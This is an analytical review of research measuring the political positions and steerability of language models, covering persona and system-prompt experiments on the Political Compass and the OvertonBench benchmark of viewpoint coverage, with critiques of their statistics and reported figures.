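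Part of the difference probably comes from how strongly the models answered. Across all roles, GPT-4 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" only 3% of the time, which kept its positions near the middle of the map. A judge may give a "strongly" rating much more readily to an essay written to argue for one side. Window area therefore depends on both which views a model can argue for and how emphatic its answers look in the chosen format, so a model that argued calmly and competently for every ideology would get a small window.

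### Inconsistencies in the published figures

Several numbers in *POW* are inconsistent. The abstract, which also appears in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's published conference record, gives 28 models, but the table has 27 rows. The method description gives 27 but names 28. Its list includes Claude 3 Opus and Command R+, which are missing from the table, and omits Command, which is in the table. Nine positions for each of 27 models would take 15,066 essays, but the paper reports more than 17,000. It also counts seven models above 50% of the map, while the table shows eight. These discrepancies don't change any model's area, but they make it harder to know which runs the table describes.

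A more serious problem is that Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same default, (0.4, 2.4), even though Claude 2.1's neutral rate in *PRISM* was nearly five times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Haiku, from the same company, is at (−6.9, −4.7). The match could be a coincidence, but it could also come from an error in copying the results or from the way the scoring handles certain answers.

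The test's scoring makes it easy for a model to reach a position like this one by accident. According to Debevc and colleagues, a respondent who strongly disagrees with all 62 propositions scores about (0.0, 4.4), which is economically central and clearly authoritarian. Someone who disagreed mildly with everything would presumably score between that point and the centre. A model could therefore score as moderately authoritarian because it objects to every proposition, including the authoritarian ones. This might also explain the results for DeepScaleR and DeepSeek-R1, which Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe as limited to economically central and somewhat authoritarian views. None of these defaults is good evidence of an authoritarian opinion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's area is less doubtful than its default, because a misplaced default changes the outline only if it falls outside the area enclosed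 by the other eight positions.

The paper's conclusion that DeepSeek models are very restrictive also needs qualifying. It groups four models under that name, with areas of 0.9%, 1.3%, 5.6% and 53.5%. Outside groups built two of them. DeepScaleR is a small model that researchers developed from a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenThinker is a Qwen model that another group trained on text generated by R1. The name DeepSeek-R1 covers both a very large model and a set of much smaller ones trained to imitate it. The study ran its open models on local computers and doesn't give a size for R1, so the 1.3% may describe one of the small ones. That leaves DeepSeek-V2 at 5.6% and an R1 of unknown size, which is weak evidence for a claim about the company's models in general.

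The paper also does not define the outline whose area it reports. An analyst could draw the smallest convex shape around all nine positions, or join the eight personas in their order around the compass. Suppose seven personas land on the corners and sides of a square 16 units wide, while the "right-wing" persona stays at the centre. The convex shape covers 64% of the map. Joining the personas in order cuts a notch into the square, which reduces the area to 48%. The two methods would give the most different results for models that fail at one role.

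### Two hundred thousand personas

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi adapted their use of roles from *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024), which used more ordinary personas. Wright and colleagues gave six models 21 persona descriptions covering gender, age, social class, nationality and political orientation, and collected 156,240 answers to the Political Compass Test. Stating a political orientation moved almost every model by a large amount. Gender and class had smaller but significant effects on most models, while age and nationality had none. The researchers also grouped similar sentences from the models' explanations and found that the same justifications recurred, even in answers that took different stances. Positions far apart on the map can therefore rest on some of the same arguments, and a measure of area would not show this.

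Bernardelle and colleagues used 200,000 personas from PersonaHub, a collection of short descriptions that a language model generated from web text. Many don't mention politics, such as a retired Olympic luge athlete and a young mother who trusts her children's caregiver. Each of seven open models answered all 62 propositions as each persona, for a total of 12.4 million answers per model. The software allowed only the four permitted labels as output, so a model could not refuse or stay neutral.

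The researchers then divided the map into a 35-by-35 grid and counted the cells that contained at least one persona. They repeated the procedure with the words "right leaning authoritarian" in front of each description, and again with "left leaning libertarian". In the table, spread refers to the personas without these labels, and the shifts are the average changes in economic and social scores from adding a label.

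| Model | Grid coverage | Spread | Shift with right-authoritarian label | Shift with left-libertarian label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.95% | 0.76 | 1.59, 1.36 | 2.83, −0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B | 17.23% | 1.23 | 1.82, 1.83 | 1.12, −1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.31% | 1.57 | 1.42, 2.66 | 0.68, −1.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.11% | 1.52 | 4.52, 3.71 | −0.74, −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.70% | 1.28 | 5.55, 6.88 | −1.77, −2.35 |
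| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.44% | 1.38 | 5.20, 6.87 | −0.90, −1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.06% | 1.45 | 4.67, 7.18 | −1.02, −1.90 |

Within a model family, the larger model covers more of the grid, but its spread doesn't increase proportionally. From the small Qwen to the large one, coverage rises by 163% and spread by 69%. From the small Llama 3.1 to the large one, coverage rises by 40% while spread falls slightly. Most of Llama's gain is in the two quadrants the small model covered least, where coverage rises from 12% to 38% and from 24% to 50%. Coverage of the other two quadrants hardly changes.

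Llama-3.1-70B's 49% means that it reached about 600 of the 1,225 cells at least once in 200,000 attempts. This is the right way to count what a model can produce at all, but it is a poor measure of how easily a person could get those positions. A user who tried a few dozen personas would probably see far fewer cells.

Adding a right-authoritarian label moved every model towards that corner, and the large models moved furthest. The left-libertarian label had a much weaker effect, at least partly because the models started near that corner. For Qwen2.5-72B, the paper reports left-libertarian shifts of 1.34 and 1.64 points in its text but 1.77 and 2.35 in its table. Both pairs are far smaller than the right-authoritarian shifts of 5.55 and 6.88 points.

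Three of the four small models moved to the economic right under the label "left leaning libertarian". Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 points to the right, further than it moved under "right leaning authoritarian". Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to express complex economic positions. The label could also be a cause, since "libertarian" on its own usually refers to supporters of free markets, and a weak model might respond to that word more than to "left". If so, the label has the same kind of problem as "right-wing liberal" in *PRISM*.

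Even without a label, the personas affected the models' political positions. Bernardelle and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 15 themes and compared each theme with the model's overall distribution. Personas connected with history leaned economically left, those connected with business leaned right, and explicitly political ones appeared unusually often near two opposite corners. These patterns were stronger in the larger models. The models inferred economic opinions from a persona's job alone. The researchers didn't compare those opinions with the views of real historians or business owners, so part of the measured coverage may come from stereotypes.

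### Llama 3.1 70B at 15% and 49%

*POW* lists the model only as "llama3" in its table but names Llama 3.1 70B in its description of the method. If both names refer to the same model, that model has a window area of 14.8% in one study and a grid coverage of 49.06% in the other.

The difference between the two measures can't explain this gap and probably makes it look smaller than it is. Nine positions could fill at most nine of the 1,225 cells, so the *POW* data would score below 1% on the grid. An outline around everything that Bernardelle and colleagues recorded would include the empty cells between the occupied ones, and would almost certainly enclose more than 49%. If either measure were used for both results, they would be further apart than the published figures. The definition could have lowered the *POW* figure only if the outline joined the personas in order and cut out notches where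 the model failed at a role.

The number and kind of personas probably matter more. *POW* has one prompt for each corner, so if the model fails to play a "left-wing authoritarian" once, the model's window loses that whole corner. Among 200,000 descriptions, a few may combine left-wing economics with strict social views without naming an ideology, as a description of a devout trade unionist might. One such persona is enough to fill a cell.

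The shape of the range could also reconcile much of the evidence. Llama-3.1-70B could respond strongly to both ideological labels and still have a small window if it mostly moves along the diagonal between the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners. Its average positions under the two labels are 10.7 units apart. A window covering 14.8% of the map has an area of about 59 square units, the same as a strip 10.7 units long and 5.5 wide. Bernardelle and colleagues tested labels only for those two corners, so their results don't show whether explicit labels would move the model to the other two.

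The remaining possible explanation is the answer format. In *POW* the model could write a neutral essay or refuse, and either would probably keep a position away from the edge of the map. With four permitted labels, it had to take a side every time, even for personas it might have declined to play in prose. Wright and colleagues compared the two formats on a Llama 3 model and found that it agreed with more propositions when it had to choose, and that it disagreed, stayed neutral or refused more often in free text. The format can therefore change this model family's answers, but the comparison doesn't measure how much it changes the area.

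A researcher could separate these explanations by giving Llama 3.1 70B the nine prompts from *POW* with forced choices instead of essays, which takes only 558 answers. If the window stayed near 15%, the format would have little effect on the gap, and the choice of personas would be the likely cause. If it grew towards 49%, the essays or their judge would be lowering the *POW* figure.

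## System-prompt experiments that measure how far a model moves

The area a model covers depends on its most extreme positions, so it is a poor measure of how much a typical instruction changes the model's answers. Bućan and colleagues measured this change in May 2026 for seven commercial models by varying the *system prompt*, the text that a developer or platform gives a model before a conversation starts. Users usually can't see this text. A company can write it by hand, and a personalised service could generate it from a user's history.

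Each of the twelve system prompts described an ideology in 70 to 250 words and told the model that it held those beliefs. The prompts pushed in four directions, towards the economic left, the economic right, social liberty or social authority, with a moderate, an intermediate and an extreme version of each. The extreme left-wing prompt described all wealth as structural theft, and the extreme authoritarian one described human nature as "dangerous, sinful, and weak". A thirteenth condition had no persona.

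The models answered each of 70 items ten times under each condition, for a total of 63,700 answers. For each item they had to pick one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a neutral option in the middle. The temperature was 0.7, so the answers varied somewhat between repeats.

The questionnaire has four axes, each scored from 0 to 100. Bućan and colleagues mainly use the economic axis, where 100 is the far left, and the society axis, where 0 is the most traditional position and 100 the most progressive. The government axis runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100.

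The table gives each model's mean displacement under the twelve prompts. It also gives areas from two follow-up experiments, in which each of four prompts asked for a position on two axes at once.

| Model | Mean displacement | Area, economy and government | Area, economy and society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
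| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 | 24.0 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

The confidence intervals for displacement are wide, and those of neighbouring models overlap, so Bućan and colleagues avoid a strict ranking and put the top three models in one tier and the other four in another. They also report a significance test between the tiers, which they call post hoc, with p = 0.029. This result carries no information, because any seven different numbers split into the highest three and the lowest four would give the same p-value. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, and 1/35 is 0.029. The areas separate the models more convincingly, with the same four models well ahead of the other three in both experiments.

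Much of the movement was away from neutral answers. Without a persona, the models chose the neutral option 37.9% of the time, compared with 1.9% under the extreme left-wing prompt and less than 1% under the extreme authoritarian and libertarian ones. The rate without a persona ranged from 6.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for Qwen. Qwen's high displacement therefore mostly reflects a shift from neutral to non-neutral answers, and is little evidence that a prompt can reverse an opinion.

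The researchers ran several checks on DeepSeek. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduced its displacement under the extreme authoritarian prompt only slightly, from 45.8 to 41.2. A long persona with no political content moved it by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four extreme political prompts, so prompt length can't explain the results. When the instructions explicitly allowed refusals, DeepSeek refused 5 of 420 items. These checks are reassuring, but DeepSeek moved less than any other model, and the other six could behave differently.

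### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

The main result is that the choice of prompt accounts for 88.2% of the variance in the models' scores on the economic axis and 93.1% on the society axis. The choice of model accounts for 2.5% and 0.7%. The interaction between prompt and model accounts for another 8.4% and 5.1%, which means that models differ in how they respond to particular prompts.

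Bućan and colleagues wrote their prompts to span the map, which more or less guarantees a large effect. They accept this objection for the prompt's share, but reply that nothing guaranteed the small share for model identity. They argue that a model with rigid guardrails would have stayed where it was, which would have produced a substantial model effect.

This reply doesn't quite work, because when prompts push equally hard in opposite directions, rigidity barely changes a model's average and shows up instead in the interaction between model and prompt. Suppose one model follows every prompt, scoring 100 under a left-wing prompt and 0 under a right-wing one, while a second, completely rigid model scores 60 under both. Their averages are 50 and 60, so model identity accounts for only 2% of the variance, while the prompt and the interaction account for 49% each.

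The conclusion that these models aren't rigid still holds, for two other reasons. If the same example had six obedient models and one rigid one, the interaction would be about 14%, well above the observed figures. And even DeepSeek moved by 24 points on average.

The shares also depend on how extreme the prompts are. Suppose the models' defaults have a standard deviation of 4 points and random noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the prompts spread the scores with a standard deviation of 30 points, model identity accounts for 1.7% of the variance. If milder prompts reduce that spread to 5 points, model identity accounts for 32%, although the models are the same. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit that kept the persona fixed, varied the wording of the questionnaire, and attributed more than 90% of the variance to model identity. Their own figure of under 3% applies when the system prompt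 contains a political manifesto, and is little help in predicting how much two chatbots will differ when a user asks both the same plain question.

### Distance moved and distance left to go

Several studies have found that models move further right than left, and further towards authoritarian positions than libertarian ones. At first sight, these seven models do the same. The extreme right-wing prompt moved them by 52.0 points on average and the extreme left-wing one by 37.8. The authoritarian prompt moved them by 49.3 points and the libertarian one by 25.5.

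Displacement depends on where a model starts, so it can rank two directions differently from proximity. For example, if a model's default is 70 on an axis from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left), a left-wing prompt might move it to 95 and a right-wing prompt to 15. The model has moved 25 points left and 55 points right, so it looks more than twice as responsive to the right-wing prompt. But the left-wing prompt was more successful by proximity, because it brought the model within 5 points of the left extreme, while the right-wing prompt left it 15 points from the right one. Dividing the distance moved by the distance available removes most of the difference, since the model covered 83% (25/30) of the way to the left extreme and 79% (55/70) of the way to the right.

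The economic results follow this pattern closely. The models moved farther toward the right but ended closer to the left extreme, at 7.9 points away compared with 11.5 for the right. Together, the displacements and end points imply an average default between about 54 and 64. For any default in that range, the models covered roughly 80% of the available distance in each direction, so there seems to be no real economic asymmetry.

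The pattern is different on the government axis, where the models started at about 56, near the middle. The extreme authoritarian prompt took them down to about 6, and the libertarian prompt took them up to about 85. They covered about 89% of the distance to full authority but only 67% of the distance to full liberty. Bućan and colleagues correctly stress that every prompt moved the models in the intended direction. They attribute the asymmetry to geometry, but the starting point explains only a small part of this gap. The libertarian prompt might just have been less forceful, which is hard to rule out with only one text per condition.

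Limited room to move left may also explain much of the asymmetry that Bernardelle and colleagues found, but it does not explain why some small models moved to the economic right when given a left-wing label.

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted eight times as far for a Republican asker as for a Democratic one. They support the same explanation with a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model leaned by default and how far right it shifted. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because it rests on six models and the shift is calculated from the default score, so any random error in that score pushes the correlation up.

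In the study by Debevc and colleagues, the results for Gemma 3 12B look different depending on whether one measures how far the model moved or where it ended up. Its economic score on the Political Compass Test was −2.7 by default, 6.9 when it answered as a supporter of laissez-faire, and −7.4 when it answered as a Marxist. It moved about twice as far to the right as to the left, but finished almost equally close to the two extremes. The end point matters most to someone who wants an essay from a particular viewpoint, while the distance moved is more useful to someone who worries that a hidden system prompt could change what users read.

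### Stronger prompts and missing combinations

Five of the seven commercial models scored less far to the economic left under the extreme left-wing prompt than under the intermediate one. On the economic and society axes together, three of them moved less under the extreme prompt. Bućan and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't merely echo the prompt, since a model that did should move further when the prompt is stronger. They think guardrails or limits learned in training could be responsible, but don't claim to have shown either.

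The questionnaire could also be responsible. A revolutionary who wants to abolish markets might reject a proposal to regulate them, and a scoring rule designed for ordinary politics could count that answer as a move to the right. The models were also already close to the left extreme, so they had little room to move further left.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in free text. Thirteen models wrote short commentaries on news events for a user whose political group the system prompt named. Six shifted less to the right for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the most right-wing group, than for "Committed Conservatives". In the responses the researchers read, the affected models tended to analyse the group from outside instead of adopting its perspective. An extreme label can apparently reduce the shift by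 changing how a model interprets the task, even if there is no limit on the views the model will express.

Extreme prompts also made the commercial models' answers shift in more similar ways. Bućan and colleagues calculated how far each model's answer to each item moved from its default and correlated these shifts between models. The average correlation rose from 0.34–0.46 under moderate prompts to 0.66–0.81 under extreme ones. Competent role-play alone could explain the increase. An extreme persona makes the answer to most items fairly obvious, and models that start with similar answers and end with the same ones must shift in similar ways.

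The follow-up experiments tested whether the models could reach unusual combinations of views when a prompt described them explicitly. On the map of economic and society views, every model finished closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the other two, by 5.8 to 12.9 points on average. On the map of economic and government views, six of the seven finished closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners, and Grok 4.3 finished almost equally close to both pairs of corners.

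The prompts for that second map never mentioned the society axis, but every model moved into its traditional half under the right-authoritarian persona and stayed in its progressive half under the other three. These models are newer than most in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's study, but their answers on separate political questions still tend to shift together. The questionnaire's overlapping axes may account for some of this.

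### Does a larger model move further?

Most of the seven developers don't publish their models' sizes, so Bućan and colleagues couldn't test this. Two other studies from 2026 included models of known size, but their results are hard to reconcile.

Debevc and colleagues compared four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion. They read the probability that a model gave to each of the four options instead of sampling answers. For each persona, they calculated the share of items on which the model's most probable answer pointed in the persona's direction. A model that ignored the content of the items would score 50%.

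For the social views of the left-libertarian persona, this share rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma to 94% in the largest, and from 63% to 89% in the Qwen models. The smallest Gemma scored 50% for every persona on both axes, so its default position near the centre of the map reflects a failure to respond to the items rather than moderation. Detailed persona descriptions moved the larger models further than short labels did, but made no difference to models below 8 billion parameters. Because each family included only four sizes, the researchers describe this as a pattern in these models, not a general law.

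Larger models also had trouble playing an authoritarian leftist. Excluding the smallest Gemma, the models gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic items, as the persona required, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. They almost never refused. In one written answer, Gemma 3 27B, playing this persona, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity. The test scores that answer as libertarian, though many authoritarian socialists would presumably have agreed with it. Part of the models' apparent failure to play the persona may therefore be due to a fault in the test.

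In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found no clear advantage for larger models. They prepared 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom, and compared the number of "yes" answers under left-wing and right-wing prompts. Usefully, this comparison doesn't depend on the model's default. They first named an ideology in the system prompt, then added its positions on nine topics, such as immigration and gun control.

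Neither kind of system prompt had much effect on most of the models, which included GPT-4.1 and eight small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted clearly on both axes, and so did Gemma 2 2B, the second smallest model in the study.

Examples in the user's message seemed to work better. Bianchi and colleagues showed the models political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, and the shift grew as they raised the number of examples from one to nine. They then reversed the test questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. Most models shifted more than before but in the wrong direction, while the Gemma and GPT-5 models still shifted in the right one. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that models may have seen similar questionnaires in training. A simpler possibility is that the examples changed how readily most models said "yes", whatever the question.

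The final experiment mixed both versions of the questions. GPT-5 mini and nano still moved on both axes in all six languages tested. Most other models moved little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English.

That last result looks inconsistent with the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, where a right-authoritarian label moved the same model a long way on both axes. The results probably differ because Bernardelle and colleagues told the model what kind of person it was, while in the final experiment by Bianchi and colleagues it saw only nine answered questions, which it could easily have treated as a guide to the answer format.

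The failure of the system prompts is more puzzling, given how far similar instructions moved the seven commercial models. Yes-or-no answers may have hidden some of the movement, since a shift from strong to mild disagreement still counts as a "no". Adding up the answers can hide more. If a left-wing persona accepts abortion and rejects gun ownership, and a right-wing persona does the opposite, both score one "yes" for personal freedom. Many of the models were also small and old, but GPT-4.1 is neither small nor especially old, and it still barely responded. Bućan and colleagues have published their twelve long prompts, and testing GPT-4.1 with them would show whether the model or the method was responsible.

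Larger models probably follow explicit personas better than smaller ones from the same family. Size does not reliably predict responsiveness across families, since Gemma 2 2B was more responsive than models three or four times as large. Differences in training are a likely reason, but none of these studies isolates their effect.

### From labels to free text

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their format may exaggerate how far a prompt moves a model. A model that would have written a hedged answer has to choose a label, and a slight change in emphasis can turn "neutral" into "agree". Labels also don't measure the quality of a model's arguments. A model that has only learned which answers libertarians pick would get the same score as one that understands libertarian economics, even though it couldn't write a useful essay.

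Fu and colleagues gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona in the system prompt and asked for prose commentaries of up to 200 words, which three judge models rated from −10 to 10. The persona accounted for only 11–25% of the variance in the ratings. Another 58–66% came from differences between individual commentaries that the experimental conditions didn't explain.

These figures and the questionnaire's 88% and 93% measure different things. Fu and colleagues analysed single responses, while Bućan and colleagues analysed scores that combine many items. Suppose a prompt accounts for 20% of the variance in single answers, and the rest varies independently from one question to the next. Averaging 70 answers divides the remaining variance by 70, so the prompt's share rises to about 95%. Both sets of figures could therefore describe the same behaviour, in which a system prompt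 almost completely determines a model's overall score but poorly predicts its answer to any one question.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that context moves models in both formats. In *Framing the Narrative*, they asked ten models about contested topics such as immigration, using both five-option questions and free text. Questions that contained an assumption favouring one side moved the answers towards that side, especially in free text. The researchers point out that a model can discuss an assumption without changing sides. Still, the result makes it unlikely that forced choices cause all the movement in the system-prompt experiments.

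The writer of a system prompt doesn't fully control a model's answers, either. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, the persona changed a model's starting answers but explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how far a user's stated identity or opinion then moved them. If a platform gave its chatbot a conservative persona, the answers would still shift with what each user said about their identity or opinions.

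## Human surveys that test how many viewpoints an answer represents

In the persona and system-prompt experiments, researchers told each model which view to take. Most people ask a question without specifying a view, and the answer may contain one view or several. Counting them requires a reference set of viewpoints for each question and a rule for deciding which of those viewpoints an answer represents. Sorensen and colleagues defined Overton pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and recommended further study of how far current models achieve it.

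OvertonBench is the most detailed attempt so far. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to supply the viewpoints and to judge whether the models' answers represented them.

### How OvertonBench finds the viewpoints

The researchers recruited 1,208 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and matched them to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions, 15 of which are political and cover subjects such as gun control, tariffs and police funding. The other 45 come from the PRISM Alignment dataset, a crowdsourced collection unrelated to Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's method of the same name. These include "Do you believe in God?", "Is piracy theft?" and one about whether children should look after their parents in old age.

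Each participant received three questions at random, so about 60 people answered each one. For each question, the participant

1. wrote an opinion of 75 to 300 characters;
2. read the answers of eight models in random order and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each represented their own perspective;
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for large online consultations, groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. So nobody has to list the possible positions in advance, and no language model classifies the opinions. The algorithm also chooses the number of groups. It found an average of 7.1 per question for the general questions and 9.6 for the political ones, ranging from 3 on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers.

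An answer *covers* a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented".

### The OvertonScore

For a question *x* with a set of viewpoints *W(x)*, the set coverage of model *M*'s answer is the share of viewpoints that it covers:

Coverage(*M*, *x*) = (1/|*W(x)*|) Σ 1[*M(x)* covers *y*]

The sum runs over every viewpoint *y* in *W(x)*, and the bracket counts as 1 if the answer covers *y* and 0 otherwise. The OvertonScore is the average over all *n* questions:

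OvertonScore(*M*) = (1/*n*) Σ Coverage(*M*, *xᵢ*)

The unweighted version gives a viewpoint held by 2% of people the same weight as one held by 60%. The weighted version replaces 1/|*W(x)*| with the share of participants who hold each viewpoint. Both versions range from 0 to 1.

Coverage and weighted coverage can differ a lot. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers only the view that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants held, and a mixed view that about 5% held. Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33, but its weighted coverage is 0.66. Poole-Dayan and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, but it matches the actual scores of OpenAI's o4-mini on that question. The other seven models all scored 0 because no group's average rating of any of their answers reached 4, though the answers may still have mentioned some of the six viewpoints.

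The table gives each model's adjusted scores, which come from a regression that allows for the difficulty of each question.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
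| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

The eight models average 0.39 unweighted and 0.48 weighted. All eight score above 0.169, which is what a model would get by covering exactly one viewpoint on every question. But a model that always covered only the largest viewpoint would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beats this, by 0.006.

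Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it. The pooled score was 0.687 (0.768 when weighted), so for nearly a third of the viewpoints, no model gave an answer that the group found mostly representative.

The models are hard to tell apart on the full set of questions. Seven of them score between 0.384 and 0.417, and only Gemma is significantly below average. The differences are clearer within each question set, but models that rank higher on one set tend to rank lower on the other, with a rank correlation of about −0.64. DeepSeek V3 is last on the political questions and first on the general ones, while o4-mini is first on the political questions and seventh on the general ones. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on using three times as many general questions as political ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues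 found that o4-mini had the highest score in an earlier version of the benchmark, with 100 participants and 30 questions, but it is fifth on the full benchmark.

Every model scores higher on the general questions. The researchers attribute this to those questions having fewer viewpoints, but that can explain only part of the gap, since the number of viewpoints on a question correlates only weakly with coverage (−0.17).

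### Viewpoints held by one person

The published weighted scores are enough to work out how many participants held some of the viewpoints. On gun control, o4-mini's weighted score of 0.661 is consistent with 39 of 59 participants, 36 who wanted stricter laws and three who held the mixed view. Half of its unweighted score therefore depends on three people. If the 59 participants were a random sample, the share of Americans who hold the mixed view could be from about 1% to 14%.

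Some viewpoints belong to a single participant. On universal basic income, three models covered one of six viewpoints with a weighted coverage of 0.017, or one person in about 60. Four others covered two viewpoints by satisfying about five people. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of 13 viewpoints and o4-mini covered 5. Their weighted scores are consistent with satisfying 50 and 53 of the 61 participants, so satisfying three more people made o4-mini's coverage two and a half times as high.

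Small changes in how participants are grouped can change a score, as a question about carbon emissions shows. A conference poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues divides the participants into 49 who want strict rules, three who want regulation balanced against its economic cost, and eight who want no regulation. The answer from o4-mini argues for strict rules and the one from Llama 4 Maverick recommends a balanced approach, so each covers one of the three groups and scores 0.33. The paper lists four viewpoints for the same question and gives both models 0.25. Its weighted scores fit 61 participants instead of 60, so the fourth viewpoint probably belongs to one person, whose inclusion lowers both scores by a quarter.

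Viewpoints like these probably do not belong in a reference set of reasonable answers. OvertonBench adopts Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, but its procedure checks for neither evidence nor substantial support. A single participant with unusual votes can count as a viewpoint, however strange the opinion. The weighted score reduces this problem but lets the largest group dominate. Requiring each viewpoint to have at least, say, 5% of the participants would be a reasonable compromise, and anyone could recalculate the scores that way because the data are public.

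The sample is also too small to include every viewpoint, so the reference set can omit real minority views even if it contains stray opinions. A view that 3% of Americans hold has a 16% chance of not appearing among 60 random participants, and a view that 1% hold will be missing more often than not.

The larger groups seem meaningful. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. These figures exclude one-person groups, which have no internal votes to compare. However, neighbouring groups overlap considerably. The mean silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the nearest other group on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.38.

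Sparse voting may explain some of the overlap and some of the tiny groups. If two people each vote on ten statements chosen at random from 60, they will on average have fewer than two in common. Real pairs probably had more in common, because participants could vote on more than ten statements and early participants all saw the same starter statements. But the algorithm still had to assign many people to groups using few shared votes.

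All the participants lived in the United States, although the general questions came from people around the world (one mentions a loan of £100). A viewpoint common in India or Nigeria but rare among Americans would be missing from the reference set, and a model that included it would get no credit. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, searched the literature up to October 2026 for comparisons of models with real human opinions. None of the four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria measured coverage separately by country or demographic group. OvertonBench's scores therefore can't show whether a model represents the range of views among older or religious Americans, for example, as well as it represents the range in the whole sample.

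### A majority or an average

Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered when a majority of the people who hold it feel represented, but they calculate coverage from the group's average rating. Suppose six people in a group of ten rate an answer 4 (mostly represented) and the other four rate it 2. A majority feel represented, but the average is 3.2, so the answer isn't counted as covering their viewpoint.

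The reverse almost never happens. If a share *q* of a group gives a rating of 4 or 5, the average can't exceed

5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 2*q*

which is below 4 whenever *q* is below one half. Apart from exact ties, the average is therefore the stricter test, and the published scores are probably lower than the definition would give. The researchers did try cut-offs from 3.6 to 4.0. The top three models on the full benchmark stayed the same, but at a typical lower cut-off about 5 of the 28 pairs of models changed order. They did not report scores under a majority rule.

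Small groups are also more likely than large ones to reach a high average by chance. Suppose each person's rating is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5, which gives an expected average of 3.5. A group of one then averages at least 4 half the time, a group of three 31% of the time, and a group of 36 less than 1% of the time. Individual opinions may well be more varied in a large group, but the group's average is steadier. This complicates Poole-Dayan and colleagues' suggestion that models often fail to cover the largest viewpoint because ratings in large groups are noisier. In the real data, larger groups gave slightly higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.25), which offsets some of the small groups' advantage.

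The cut-off could favour one-sided answers. If a question has two viewpoints and an answer gives each the same space, everyone might feel half represented and rate it 3, for a coverage of 0. An answer that argues for one side might get a 5 from that side and a 1 from the other, for a coverage of 0.5. Nobody has shown that people use the scale this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging to future work. But o4-mini's answer on carbon emissions argues for strict rules and had a weighted coverage of 0.80, a score it could have got just by agreeing with the majority.

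This makes the gap between the models' 0.39 and the theoretical maximum of 1.0 hard to interpret. The highest coverage on any political question was 0.75, by DeepSeek V3 on whether Russia is an ally. The poster includes a made-up example of what an answer with perfect coverage might look like, but no participant rated it. It would be useful to have participants rate an answer written to satisfy every group, which would show how high a score is possible in practice.

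### Neutral answers and pluralistic answers

The 15 political questions come from a study of perceived slant by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the three researchers collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

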